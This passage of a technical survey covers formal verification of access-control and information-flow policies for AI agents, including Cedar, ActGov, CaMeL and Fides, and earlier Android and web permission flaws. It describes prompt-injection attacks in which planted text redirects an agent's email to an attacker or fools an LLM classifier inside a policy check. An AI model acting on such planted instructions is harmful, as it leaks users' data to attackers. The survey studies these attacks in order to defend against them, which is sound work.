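Hu and colleagues then test the requirements themselves, which is the most useful part of their advice for anyone checking an agent. An engineer reverses a rule, so that it denies what it used to allow, and runs all the checks again. If they all still pass, none of the requirements depends on that rule, and the earlier passing result was no evidence that the rule was correct. For the email agent, suppose the only requirement is that private files never leave the company. Reversing rule 1 stops the agent from writing to colleagues at all, but the check still passes. The engineer then knows to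 add a requirement that ordinary email to colleagues gets through. A second test, which Hu and colleagues call confinement checking, checks whether the policy grants access beyond what the requirements describe.

The guidance excludes discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Hu and colleagues point out that when Ann lets Bob read a file, nothing stops Bob from copying it and sharing the copy. Copying involves data flow over several calls, but even without considering data flow, permissions become much harder to check once users can pass them on.

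### When rights can be passed on

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a series of basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

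The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that did not have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof shows that a permission table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
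- The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's current position and state.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for the current rights and replaces them with new ones.
- When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary permission system is safe.

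Nothing in this proof prevents an engineer from showing that one particular system is safe. It rules out a general method, and researchers have since worked out which restrictions bring one back. A lecture outline, UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), and slides from Purdue University list the main results:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands cannot create anything | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
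| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes, but also hard in the worst case |
| Each command tests at most one right, and nothing can be destroyed | Yes |
| Each command tests at most two rights, and nothing can be removed or destroyed | No |

Some of these restrictions are impractical. Harrison and colleagues call systems with one operation per command "not terribly realistic", since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. An agent that starts a helper agent and gives it a tool also needs two operations. Other researchers designed systems that avoid the problem. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in 1976 whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

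An engineer who runs TLC with a fixed number of agents assumes that no new agents are created, so the result does not cover a system that can start more.

The definition of a leak also needs care. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. One comes from counting a leak whenever a right enters a cell where it was absent just before. Under that definition, a system that takes a tool away from an agent after each task and returns it for the next has a leak. They argue for comparing with the starting state instead, and show that safety is still undecidable.

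### SMT solvers, Zelkova and Cedar

Cloud companies mostly avoid this difficulty by asking the simpler question about one request and a fixed set of rules. That question suits an SMT solver, because a request has a known list of fields and a typical policy language has no loops. The solver could find the queue deadline problem without anyone working out that the counterexample needs six values.

Amazon's tool Zelkova translates the access policies of Amazon's cloud into formulas for SMT solvers. It can determine, for example, whether a policy lets anyone on the internet read a customer's stored files. Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language. Amazon later designed a new one, Cedar, so that people could read its policies and automated reasoning tools could analyze them. Cedar has only one way to combine rules, in which a matching `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule.

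Amazon now uses Cedar for agents in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the policies before allowing or denying access. Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything that no policy permits. AWS justifies this design by arguing that reasoning about the policies has to be easier than reasoning about the agent's behavior.

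AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool. Only the user John may issue refunds, and only for $500 or less. In simplified notation, the policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == process_refund, resource)
when { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
```

The policy is slightly wrong because it blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. An engineer could find the error by asking a solver for a refund by John that the requirement allows and the policy blocks. The only answer is $500. But someone first has to write the requirement in a form the solver can use.

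AgentCore's built-in analysis checks mainly for problems that can be detected without such a requirement. A developer can describe a rule in plain English, and the service drafts a Cedar policy and checks that it fits the tool's inputs. According to AWS, automated reasoning then identifies policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions nothing can satisfy. AWS News' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) also lists conflicts and redundant policies. Catching conditions that nothing can satisfy is useful because a `forbid` rule with such a condition offers no protection. But an analysis of the Cedar text alone cannot show that the limit should include $500.

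AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) reports that Amazon has extended these policies to 12 operations on an agent's stored memory, so that a company can restrict each user to their own data. The refund policy still applies to each call separately, so John could issue ten refunds of $499. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* reports that Amazon has also added limits on the rate of calls, but these do not limit the total amount refunded.

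### ActGov: checking every possible record

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach for agents under prompt injection. A language model drafts the policy from descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks. The SMT solver Z3 checks each draft against security requirements, and an administrator confirms the result. While the agent runs, ordinary code applies the finished policy to every tool call.

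Exact rules are hard to write for the free text in tool calls, so ActGov reduces each call and its context to records, each with a short list of possible values. One record shows whether the call sends data out, and another shows whether the user's task permits that. A third shows where an argument came from, with six options that include "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". The policy refers only to these records. For example, one rule denies any call that sends data out when the task does not permit it.

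For each security requirement, Z3 receives this question:

∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Requirement(r, v)

Here *r* is a combination of record values and *v* is the verdict, allow or deny. The formula is satisfiable if some legal combination leads the policy to a verdict that breaks the requirement. If Z3 finds such a combination, it is a counterexample, and the language model revises the policy. Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy only when Z3 finds no counterexample to any requirement. Since there are finitely many combinations, this result covers all of them without assuming that flaws show up in small instances.

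They tested ActGov on two sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo covers areas such as banking, travel and office work. AgentDyn is harder for a policy because the agent often has to take a legitimate address or instruction from outside content that also contains an attack. They used half the attack cases to develop the policies and the other half for testing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without a defense and then with ActGov.

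| Test | Agent's language model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7 → 71.4 | 6.9 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7 → 73.5 | 3.1 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8 → 75.5 | 6.1 → 0 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 → 61.2 | 3.6 → 0 |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7 → 66.7 | 4.6 → 0.4 |
| AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0 → 61.7 | 3.6 → 0.4 |
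| AgentDyn | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7 → 60.0 | 8.6 → 0.7 |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o mini | 46.7 → 43.3 | 11.1 → 0.7 |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, although most failed even without it. It lowered the task completion rate by 0 to 17 percentage points. On AgentDyn, ActGov did far better than the four other defenses. None of the four completed more than 30% of tasks with any language model, and two completed none. ActGov's lead on AgentDojo was less consistent. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, a rival defense called Progent completed 81.6% of tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks, which some companies might prefer.

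The policies did not transfer well. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. With the AgentDyn policy on AgentDojo, it completed 22%. A policy that blocks almost everything can meet every security requirement and so pass the Z3 check. Human review may also have helped. With a shorter, fully automatic process and half the development data, the best policy on AgentDyn allowed 53% of tasks, compared with 60% for the reviewed one, and policies drafted by two other language models allowed about 30%. Zhang and colleagues do not report a run without Z3, so their results do not isolate the effect of the formal check.

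A more basic limit is that a language model fills in some of the records. Code can determine whether a tool sends data out, but ActGov uses a language model to classify where an argument came from and what role it plays. Several of the most important rules depend on these classifications, including the one that denies targets taken from untrusted content. If planted text leads the language model to classify an attacker's address as user-supplied, the policy may allow the email, even though everything Z3 established about the policy is still true. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by isolating the language model from the final decision and making it choose from a fixed list. A language model still has to recognize injected content, because "untrusted injected content" is one of the options, although they say that ActGov does not rely on the agent's underlying language model to recognize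 malicious instructions.

Amazon's policies can now depend on a similar judgment. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows how a policy can block a call when Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, gives the call a risk score above a chosen threshold. A solver can work out what the policy does at every score from 0 to 1, but it can't predict what score a cleverly worded attack will get.

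## What these tools found in earlier protocols and app permission systems

A system can fail even when its policy decides every request correctly, because one step changes what the next step can do. Web browsers, phones and cloud databases all have this problem, and engineers have checked designs for all three in Alloy or TLA+. The browser and phone designs also had to withstand attacks, so their formal models needed to include an attacker.

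### Writing an attacker into a formal model

The classic attacker comes from the study of cryptographic protocols, in which parties exchange messages over a network to agree on a key or prove who they are. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao treated the attacker as the network itself. Their attacker can read, block and replay every message and can build new messages from pieces of old ones, but cannot decrypt anything without the key. A simplified TLA+ version needs two actions:

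```
Overhear(m) == /\ m \in sent
               /\ known' = known \cup Parts(m, known)
               /\ UNCHANGED sent

Forge(m) == /\ m \in Buildable(known)
            /\ sent' = sent \cup {m}
            /\ UNCHANGED known
```

Here `sent` is the set of messages on the network and `known` is everything the attacker has learned. `Parts` gives whatever the attacker can extract from a message with the keys in `known`, and `Buildable` gives every message the attacker can assemble. Blocking a message needs no separate action, because nothing in the description forces a message to arrive. The checker mixes these two actions with the honest parties' steps in every possible order, and an attack appears as a counterexample, so the engineer does not have to think of any particular attack. Messages can be nested without limit, so the engineer has to cap their size.

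Wayne's *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* describes two patterns for modeling attackers who do not control a network. In one, the model gives the outside world its own actions, which can happen at any step. Wayne's example is a controller that tries to keep a value, such as a temperature, between 2 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the world can change the value at any moment, no controller can guarantee that it stays in range, but the engineer can still check that the controller's own steps never push it out. Similarly, an agent's designers can't stop strangers from planting text on web pages, but they can check what the agent's permitted calls could do afterwards.

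In the other pattern, the attacker is a participant who can do everything the others can, and more. Wayne describes nodes that pass a signal around a ring. The first node treats the signal's return as confirmation that all the others have received it. An attacking node can act as if it has received the signal before it arrives, so if the last node in the ring is an attacker, the first node may get a false confirmation.

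Prompt injection is easier to describe in one respect, because planted text gives the agent no new tools. If the formal model already lets the language model make any permitted call at any time, the engineer only has to add the attacker's own actions, such as publishing a web page or running a tool server.

These descriptions are easy to get wrong without noticing. Wayne first reported that the controller settles in the right range if the outside interference eventually stops, and TLC found no violation. Markus Kuppe, TLC's lead developer, later noticed that the world could set any value, so each of the controller's own steps also counted as interference. The interference could therefore never stop, so the property held vacuously. Wayne corrected the property by counting as interference only changes that the controller could not have made.

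### Web security in Alloy

*Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) models browsers, servers, scripts and web requests in about 2,000 lines of Alloy and defines three attackers. A web attacker runs a site that the user visits. A network attacker can also read, block and forge unencrypted traffic, roughly like Dolev and Yao's attacker with access to the user's browser. A gadget attacker is a web attacker who can also place content, such as a link in a comment, on an honest site. The gadget attacker most resembles someone who files a malicious bug report for a development assistant to read.

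Akhawe and colleagues checked two goals. The first is that a new browser feature should not break anything existing sites rely on for security. The second, which they call session integrity, is that a server should not take a sensitive action because of a request an attacker caused. To check session integrity, they recorded the cause of each request, such as a script or an earlier request, and used Alloy to search for an attacker anywhere in the chain of causes.

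They applied this description to five security mechanisms with a scope of 8, and Alloy found a flaw in every one:

| Mechanism | Lines added | What an attacker could do | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin header | 25 | Bounce a site's own request back to it, so that the site trusts it | Yes |
| Cross-origin resource sharing | 80 | Answer a permission check meant for another site | Yes |
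| Referer validation | 35 | Send a site a request that seems to come from the site itself | No |
| HTML5 forms | 20 | Send a site a kind of request it assumes other sites cannot send | No |
| WebAuth login system | 214 | Log a user in under the attacker's account | No |

The first four flaws all involve redirects, in which a server responds to a request by sending the browser to another address. For example, a site that uses Referer validation checks which page each request came from and rejects requests from other sites, except at its login page. Suppose a user follows a link from this honest site to an attacker's site, which redirects the browser back with a harmful request. The browser still gives the honest site as the source of the request, so the honest site accepts it.

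The researcher who proposed Referer validation had also checked it in Alloy and concluded that it was secure. That earlier formal model omitted redirects and links between sites, so the attack could not happen in it, even with a larger scope. The third premise, that the formal model covers what an attacker can do, clearly failed here.

Leaving behavior unspecified can expose attacks. The attack on cross-origin resource sharing needs an honest server that redirects requests to an address of the attacker's choosing, as many real sites do. Akhawe and colleagues did not describe such a server, but their model allowed any server response that no rule excluded, so Alloy's search included this one.

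Finding the HTML5 flaw took only 20 new lines of model code, although hundreds of experts had reviewed the specification. The HTML5 working group adopted the proposed fix. Akhawe and colleagues also confirmed the login attack on Stanford's real system, and a similar system at Berkeley had the same flaw. Manual review remained the usual method for browser features long afterwards, and *WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022) describes it as error-prone.

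The evidence that the fixes work is weaker than the evidence for the flaws. The SAT solver found each counterexample in under 90 seconds, after a translation that took between 24 seconds and 10 minutes. After the researchers fixed the HTML5 flaw, the solver had no counterexample to find and had to rule out every case. Its running time grew exponentially with the scope, and it ran out of memory at scopes above 8.

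Akhawe and colleagues also assumed that a user may visit any site, including the attacker's, but never mistakes the attacker's site for an honest one. Otherwise the user could type a password into the attacker's page, which would defeat almost any design. Prompt injection shows that the equivalent assumption is false for agents, because a language model can treat planted text as the user's instructions. Session integrity is also harder to require of an agent, because once the agent has read an untrusted page, that page could have caused any later call in the session.

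### Android's permission protocol

Android apps can offer services to each other and use permissions to control access. An app can define its own permission and set its protection level. Android grants a "normal" permission to every app that asks for it, and a "signature" permission only to apps from the same developer as the app that defined it.

In *Detection of Design Flaws in the Android Permission Protocol through Bounded Verification*, Bagheri, Kang and colleagues described these rules in Alloy, based on Google's documentation. An abridged version takes 66 lines and has three operations: installing an app, uninstalling one, and having one app use another's component. The property is that an app can use a component only if it holds a permission at least as strict as the one the component's developer specified.

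With a scope of 5, Alloy found a counterexample in about four seconds. The researchers later built two small apps to reproduce it. One is an address book that protects its contacts with a signature-level permission called ADBOOK_READ. The attack has three steps:

1. The user installs a malicious app that defines a permission with the same name at the normal level, and requests it.
2. The user installs the address book. Android already has a permission with this name, so it ignores the stricter definition.
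3. The malicious app reads the contacts.

The attack works because the address book's component stores only the name of the permission that protects it, not the protection level. It succeeded on both Android versions tested, 2.3.7 and 4.4.4. An agent policy could have the same flaw if it allows a tool by name and a malicious server can register that name first.

Refusing to install an app that defines a permission name already in use does not fully fix the flaw. When Bagheri and colleagues added this rule, Alloy found another attack. One malicious app defines the permission, a second one obtains it, and the user uninstalls the first. Android deletes the definition but lets the second app keep the permission. The user can then install the address book without a conflict, and the second app can read its contacts. Android therefore also has to revoke a permission from every app that holds it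 when the user uninstalls the app that defined it.

The Android documentation did not specify what happens to granted permissions after an app is uninstalled. Bagheri and colleagues left this open in their model, so Alloy checked every possibility. This also exposed a flaw in the temporary permissions that give access to part of an app's stored data, but the flaw existed only up to Android 2.3.7, because later versions revoked those permissions after an uninstall. A counterexample from an incomplete model may therefore show a gap in the documentation, and someone has to test the real system to find out whether it has the flaw too. Alloy also rediscovered a known attack in which an app gets another app to use a permission on its behalf.

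Mark Murphy, an independent security researcher, described the naming flaw in a 2014 blog post before it was found with Alloy. A team using the proof assistant Coq missed it while proving similar security properties of Android's permission system. Their formal model assumed that Android would refuse to install an app that defined an existing permission, the same rule that Bagheri and colleagues tried as a repair. Like a bounded search, the proof depended on the model's assumptions, and it did not apply to Android because Android had no such rule.

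The flaw mattered in practice because 161 of the roughly 1,500 apps that Bagheri and colleagues examined used their own permissions to protect a component. Just under 5% of all the apps additionally checked who was calling, which can stop the attack if the developer knows in advance which apps to trust.

### COVERT and combinations of apps

The closest precedent for checking an agent's tools is COVERT, which searches for harmful combinations of Android apps. *COVERT*, by Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, describes an app that may not make phone calls but sends a request to another app that may. If the second app does not check which app sent the request, the first can use it to call a premium-rate number. This is the confused deputy problem again, and a reviewer who reads each app's permissions separately would see nothing wrong.

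COVERT analyzes each app's compiled code to work out which messages the app sends and accepts, and whether an incoming message can trigger a protected action without a permission check. It turns the results into a separate Alloy module for each app and combines these modules with a description of Android that the researchers wrote once by hand. Alloy searches the combination for an app that can reach a permission it lacks, either directly or through a chain of other apps. When the user adds or updates an app, COVERT regenerates only that app's module, but Alloy must search the new combination.

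The researchers ran COVERT on 500 apps in ten groups of 50, with each group representing the apps on one phone. Alloy took between 3 and 12 minutes per group, not counting the time to extract the modules. For one group of open-source apps, they read the code behind all 30 warnings and confirmed 18 as real vulnerabilities. In one false alarm, a relaxation app sent a message that a texting app would accept, but the message lacked the fields needed to send a text.

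Bagheri and colleagues also tested how many more violations Alloy finds when it checks apps in combination. They used rules from an earlier tool, Kirin, against dangerous sets of permissions, such as permission to both receive and write text messages. On 50 malicious apps, Alloy found 30 violations when it checked the apps one at a time and 52 when it also considered combinations. For one rule, the number rose from 2 to 11. They do not report checking the 22 additional violations by hand, so some may be false alarms too.

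A later comparison was much less favorable to COVERT. In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested it against their own tool, DIALDroid, on small apps built for testing. COVERT found 11 of the leaks between apps and missed 12 or 13 (the paper's count and its percentage differ slightly). It also raised 323 false alarms, so only 3.3% of its warnings were correct. DIALDroid found 22 leaks with no false alarms. On 57 apps from Google Play, COVERT crashed after 26 hours, while DIALDroid finished in about six.

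Bosu and colleagues report that COVERT missed all nine cases of privilege escalation, the problem it was designed to find. This result is less damaging than it looks because they use the term for a receiving app that gets data it has no permission to read, while COVERT mainly checks for a sending app that gets the receiver to use a permission the sender lacks. COVERT's developers only sketched an extension for data leaks, such as one app saving data to a memory card and another sending it out.

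The false alarms are a more serious criticism. Bosu and colleagues attribute them to mistakes in working out which app would receive which message, and the crash happened while COVERT was generating its formal models. Both problems arose in translating the code to Alloy, so a better search program would not have fixed them.

DIALDroid stores facts about each app in a database and finds dangerous pairs with ordinary queries rather than a model checker. For 110,150 apps, analyzing the code took 6,340 hours of computing, but matching the apps took only 82 minutes. It missed cases in which the data passed through an intermediate component. An engineer who only wants to know which pairs of tools could leak data may therefore need only a database query. Alloy is more useful for longer chains, or for exceptions that affect each other.

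The number of leaks also depends heavily on what counts as letting data out. Among 100,206 Google Play apps, Bosu and colleagues found 16,712 app pairs in which the receiving app gained data it had no permission to read and leaked it. Some of these leaks were entries in the phone's own log. When they counted only data sent over the web or by text message, 325 pairs remained.

COVERT has to analyze an Android app's code to work out which messages the app can send. Checking an agent doesn't require this step. The agent's language model can copy any tool's output into any other tool's input, so an engineer can assume that every such connection exists. This assumption avoids COVERT's main source of error, but it also connects every tool that reads private data to every tool that sends data out. The check will therefore raise a warning for each such pair unless the policy restricts what may flow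 between them.

COVERT also models a phone at a single point in time. In a later paper, Sadeghi, Jabbarvand and colleagues, three of whom also developed COVERT, argue that permission analyses miss attacks when they ignore timing. The naming attack on Android, for example, depends on which app the user installs first.

### Chord and Amazon's TLA+ designs

Faults can produce the same kind of surprising sequence without an attacker. Chord is a protocol for finding data spread over many computers, which form a ring and keep repairing it as machines join, leave or fail. Its designers at MIT had listed provable correctness among its main advantages. Pamela Zave then modeled it in Alloy and found serious bugs in how it maintained the ring. By that time, Chord had influenced several commercial systems and won an award for lasting impact.

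Zave's result helped convince an engineer at Amazon that formal methods could work on real systems, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). The engineer tried Alloy first but found no practical way to represent some of Amazon's data, such as lists of records with several fields. TLA+ handled these better, and Amazon's engineers later used it for ten large systems.

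The best-known case is DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. The engineer who designed its copying and recovery methods had tested them extensively with simulated network failures and had written informal proofs that exposed several early bugs. He or she then learned TLA+ and used it to describe the design in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. A particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, mixed with other activity, could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps.

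This bug shows that a model with few objects can still have a long counterexample. Alloy 6 and Apalache would both have missed it at their default limit of 10 steps, while TLC has no such limit. The agent leaks described so far take only a few calls, but a design with retries, expiring approvals and several agents could have a leak that takes many more.

In another case, a bug passed several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer who had just learned TLA+ used it to describe the design, and TLC found the bug within seconds. TLC also showed that the bug could still occur by a different route despite a fix the team had already designed and reviewed, much as Alloy did with the first repair to Android.

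Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at all levels got useful results after two to three weeks of learning TLA+. Its use also spread, and according to AWS slides (2023), the company's code contains more than 100 TLA+ descriptions. Both accounts come from people who promoted the method inside Amazon, and neither compares it with spending the same weeks on more testing. They do mention one description that revealed no bugs but cleared up ambiguities in the documentation.

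They also report that the method could not show whether the code followed the design, which takes a separate conformance check. It also could not predict the slowdowns that occur when delayed requests make clients retry, adding load and causing more delays. An agent that keeps retrying a slow tool could cause the same problem while obeying every rule in its policy.

### Which of these conditions agents meet

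The successful studies had three advantages: a fairly stable design, a few kinds of object, and a property that was easy to state.

Stability lets engineers reuse their work. When the DynamoDB engineer later designed a way to move data between data centers, they only had to add to the existing description, and TLC found a bug in the new feature before anyone built it. An agent's tools can change whenever a user connects another server, but the agent loop, the enforcement point and the way the policy combines its rules change less often. An engineer could describe these once and generate the part about tools automatically, as COVERT does for apps. The generated part could be less reliable than COVERT's, which comes from an app's compiled code. An agent's host may have only a description written by the server's owner, who can change what the tool does without changing the description.

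Agent designs also have few kinds of object. Agents, tools, files, recipients and grants are enough to model most of the flaws described so far, and Android's rules needed a similar number. The arguments of a tool call are harder to model. An email has a list of recipients and perhaps several attachments, each with its own origin, and Amazon's engineer could not represent this kind of nested data well in Alloy. An engineer can reduce the email to a few facts, such as whether any recipient is outside the company, but if they define one of those facts carelessly, the search will never include the email that exposes the mistake.

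The property for Android was "every access is authorized", and for DynamoDB it was "no saved data is lost". For an agent, "no private file reaches an outside address" is just as easy to write. A property for the double purchase, in which two agents each buy an item within their limits, is much harder to write because it has to specify how many items the user wanted.

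## Unintended data flows between an agent's tools

To check that no private file reaches an outside address, a formal model needs secrecy and trust labels that stay correct after the agent summarizes a file or combines it with other data. Security researchers, who have worked on this problem since the 1970s, solve it with a fixed rule that determines the label of anything derived from labelled data.

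### Labels and how they combine

The simplest labels mark data as public or secret, and as trusted or untrusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. A summary of a public web page and a secret file is secret, and a plan based on the user's request and a stranger's email is untrusted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe finer labels. A secrecy label can list the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A trust label can list the people who may have written the data. These lists add up, because a summary could contain something from any of the writers. With the symbol ⊔ for combining labels:

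- Readers: {Ann, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}
- Writers: {Ann, Bob, Carol} ⊔ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan}

These rules miss secrets that are revealed only when an agent combines several pieces of information. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents that infer a sensitive conclusion from ordinary tool results, with no attacker involved. For example, a team calendar might show that a colleague leaves early every Thursday, and a shared expense sheet might show Thursday parking fees at a cancer clinic. The whole team may read both, so the rules also let the whole team read what an agent infers from them.

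A source is a tool whose results bring in private or untrusted data, such as one that reads the inbox. A sink is a tool whose calls have consequences outside the agent, such as one that sends email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rules are enough for most sinks. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule lets the agent send data only to people who may read it.

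For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either rule. A user can therefore have the agent send a private file to a new accountant who is not yet on the list of readers, as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. This is a form of declassification, a deliberate, authorized step that lowers the secrecy label of data. Endorsement is the corresponding step for trust, such as when a user confirms that the agent may act on a stranger's email.

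### One context for every tool result

An agent's tool results all go into one long text, the context, so any of them may have influenced the tool, recipient or wording of the next call. In an ordinary program, by contrast, an engineer can trace which variables depend on a private file.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls precise label tracking through a language model an open challenge. Its example is a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control can only determine whether the agent gets the key, but the designers also want the key to go to that server and nowhere else.

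The usual solution is to give the whole context one label. *SPA* (2026) describes this as combining the labels of everything the language model has seen and checking each later tool call against the combined label. This is safe but crude, because the label can only become more restrictive as the agent works.

Searching each call for copied text would be less restrictive, but it would miss many data flows. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that an agent may paraphrase or translate what it read. A web page can also change which tool the agent calls without any of the page's text appearing in the call. An agent can also store something in memory and use it days later, so the label has to be stored with it.

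NeuroTaint, an auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, analyzes an agent's logs after a run. If a call contains nothing that resembles a suspect source, NeuroTaint checks whether the agent would still have made the call with that source removed. On 400 test scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, it detected 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. This is useful for an audit, but an attacker could exploit an enforcement point that missed about one flow in fifteen.

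Cai and colleagues also conclude that Fides, the agent system built by Costa and colleagues, misses cases where a web page only changes which tool the agent calls. But Fides's trusted-action rule, as defined, would block such a call if the language model chose it after reading an untrusted page. The rule would also block a harmless call made at the same point.

### Assuming that the language model may do anything

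The standard assumption is that the language model may choose any permitted call, with any arguments, at every step. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes the language model as a process that can return any string. Alloy needs no extra code to express this assumption.

A check that finds no leak requires no trust in the language model. Within the check's bound, the result holds even if planted text has taken over the model or the company replaces it. The result also covers unintentional mistakes and badly designed tasks. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five language models on 147 tasks with no attacker, and passwords and similar credentials still crossed from one system into another while the agents did what the users had asked. This happened because the tasks led the agents to read in one system and write in another.

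The disadvantage is that the check becomes less precise. Because "any arguments" includes the full text of everything the agent has read, the check treats every outgoing message after a single private read as a leak, even one that just says "See you at noon."

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* raises the related concern that some counterexamples may need outputs no real language model would produce, and that engineers may struggle to tell these from real flaws. This is less serious when there is an attacker, who can keep trying new wordings until one works, than for accidental leaks, which may be possible but extremely unlikely. Assuming a better-behaved language model would reduce false alarms, but the result would then depend on trusting that model. A better option is to limit what the language model sees.

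### Keeping values out of the context

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

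This still leaves an opening. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. Planted text in the email could make the quarantined language model return the attacker's address instead. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with this. The privileged language model first turns the request into a program, roughly like this:

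```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records that `address` came from `email` and is therefore untrusted. A policy can require the user's approval before the agent sends the message, unless the user already trusts that address. The program can contain if-statements, but CaMeL finalizes it before any tool runs, so planted text cannot add a step.

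Fides is more flexible. It hides a value in a variable only if showing the value would make the context's label more restrictive. The language model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the value, or inspect it and accept the stricter label. It can also ask a quarantined language model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer in a trusted decision, because planted text can then influence only one bit. But these bits add up, and twenty yes-or-no answers about a secret are enough to pick out one value from about a million.

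Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues later used for ActGov. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The ordinary agent puts every tool result in its context.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
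| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Checking calls against a single context label prevented the ordinary agent from completing most of its banking and messaging tasks, and Fides completed some of these. In travel, the policy permitted many of the necessary calls even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks didn't lower the agent's score. Fides did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger language model, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

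Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But some of the failures were intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent.

The checks stopped every attack that the policies covered, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. This count excludes attacks that the policies allowed, such as posting a message with no link or private data. It also excludes attacks that only corrupted a text. Labels do not prevent these, so a malicious email can still make a summary wrong.

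Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to labels. In practice, an agent without labels usually asks the user to approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with them needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. They found that even basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than Fides.

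Part of the saving comes from endorsement. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a careless endorsement lets through everything in the email, including any planted text. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for declassification because whether the agent may reveal something private depends heavily on the situation. Prudentia asks the user about each such call separately.

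### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues used Alloy to check an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools:

- `list_events` returns all events with their details.
- `update_event` changes an event.
- `send_email` sends an email to an address.

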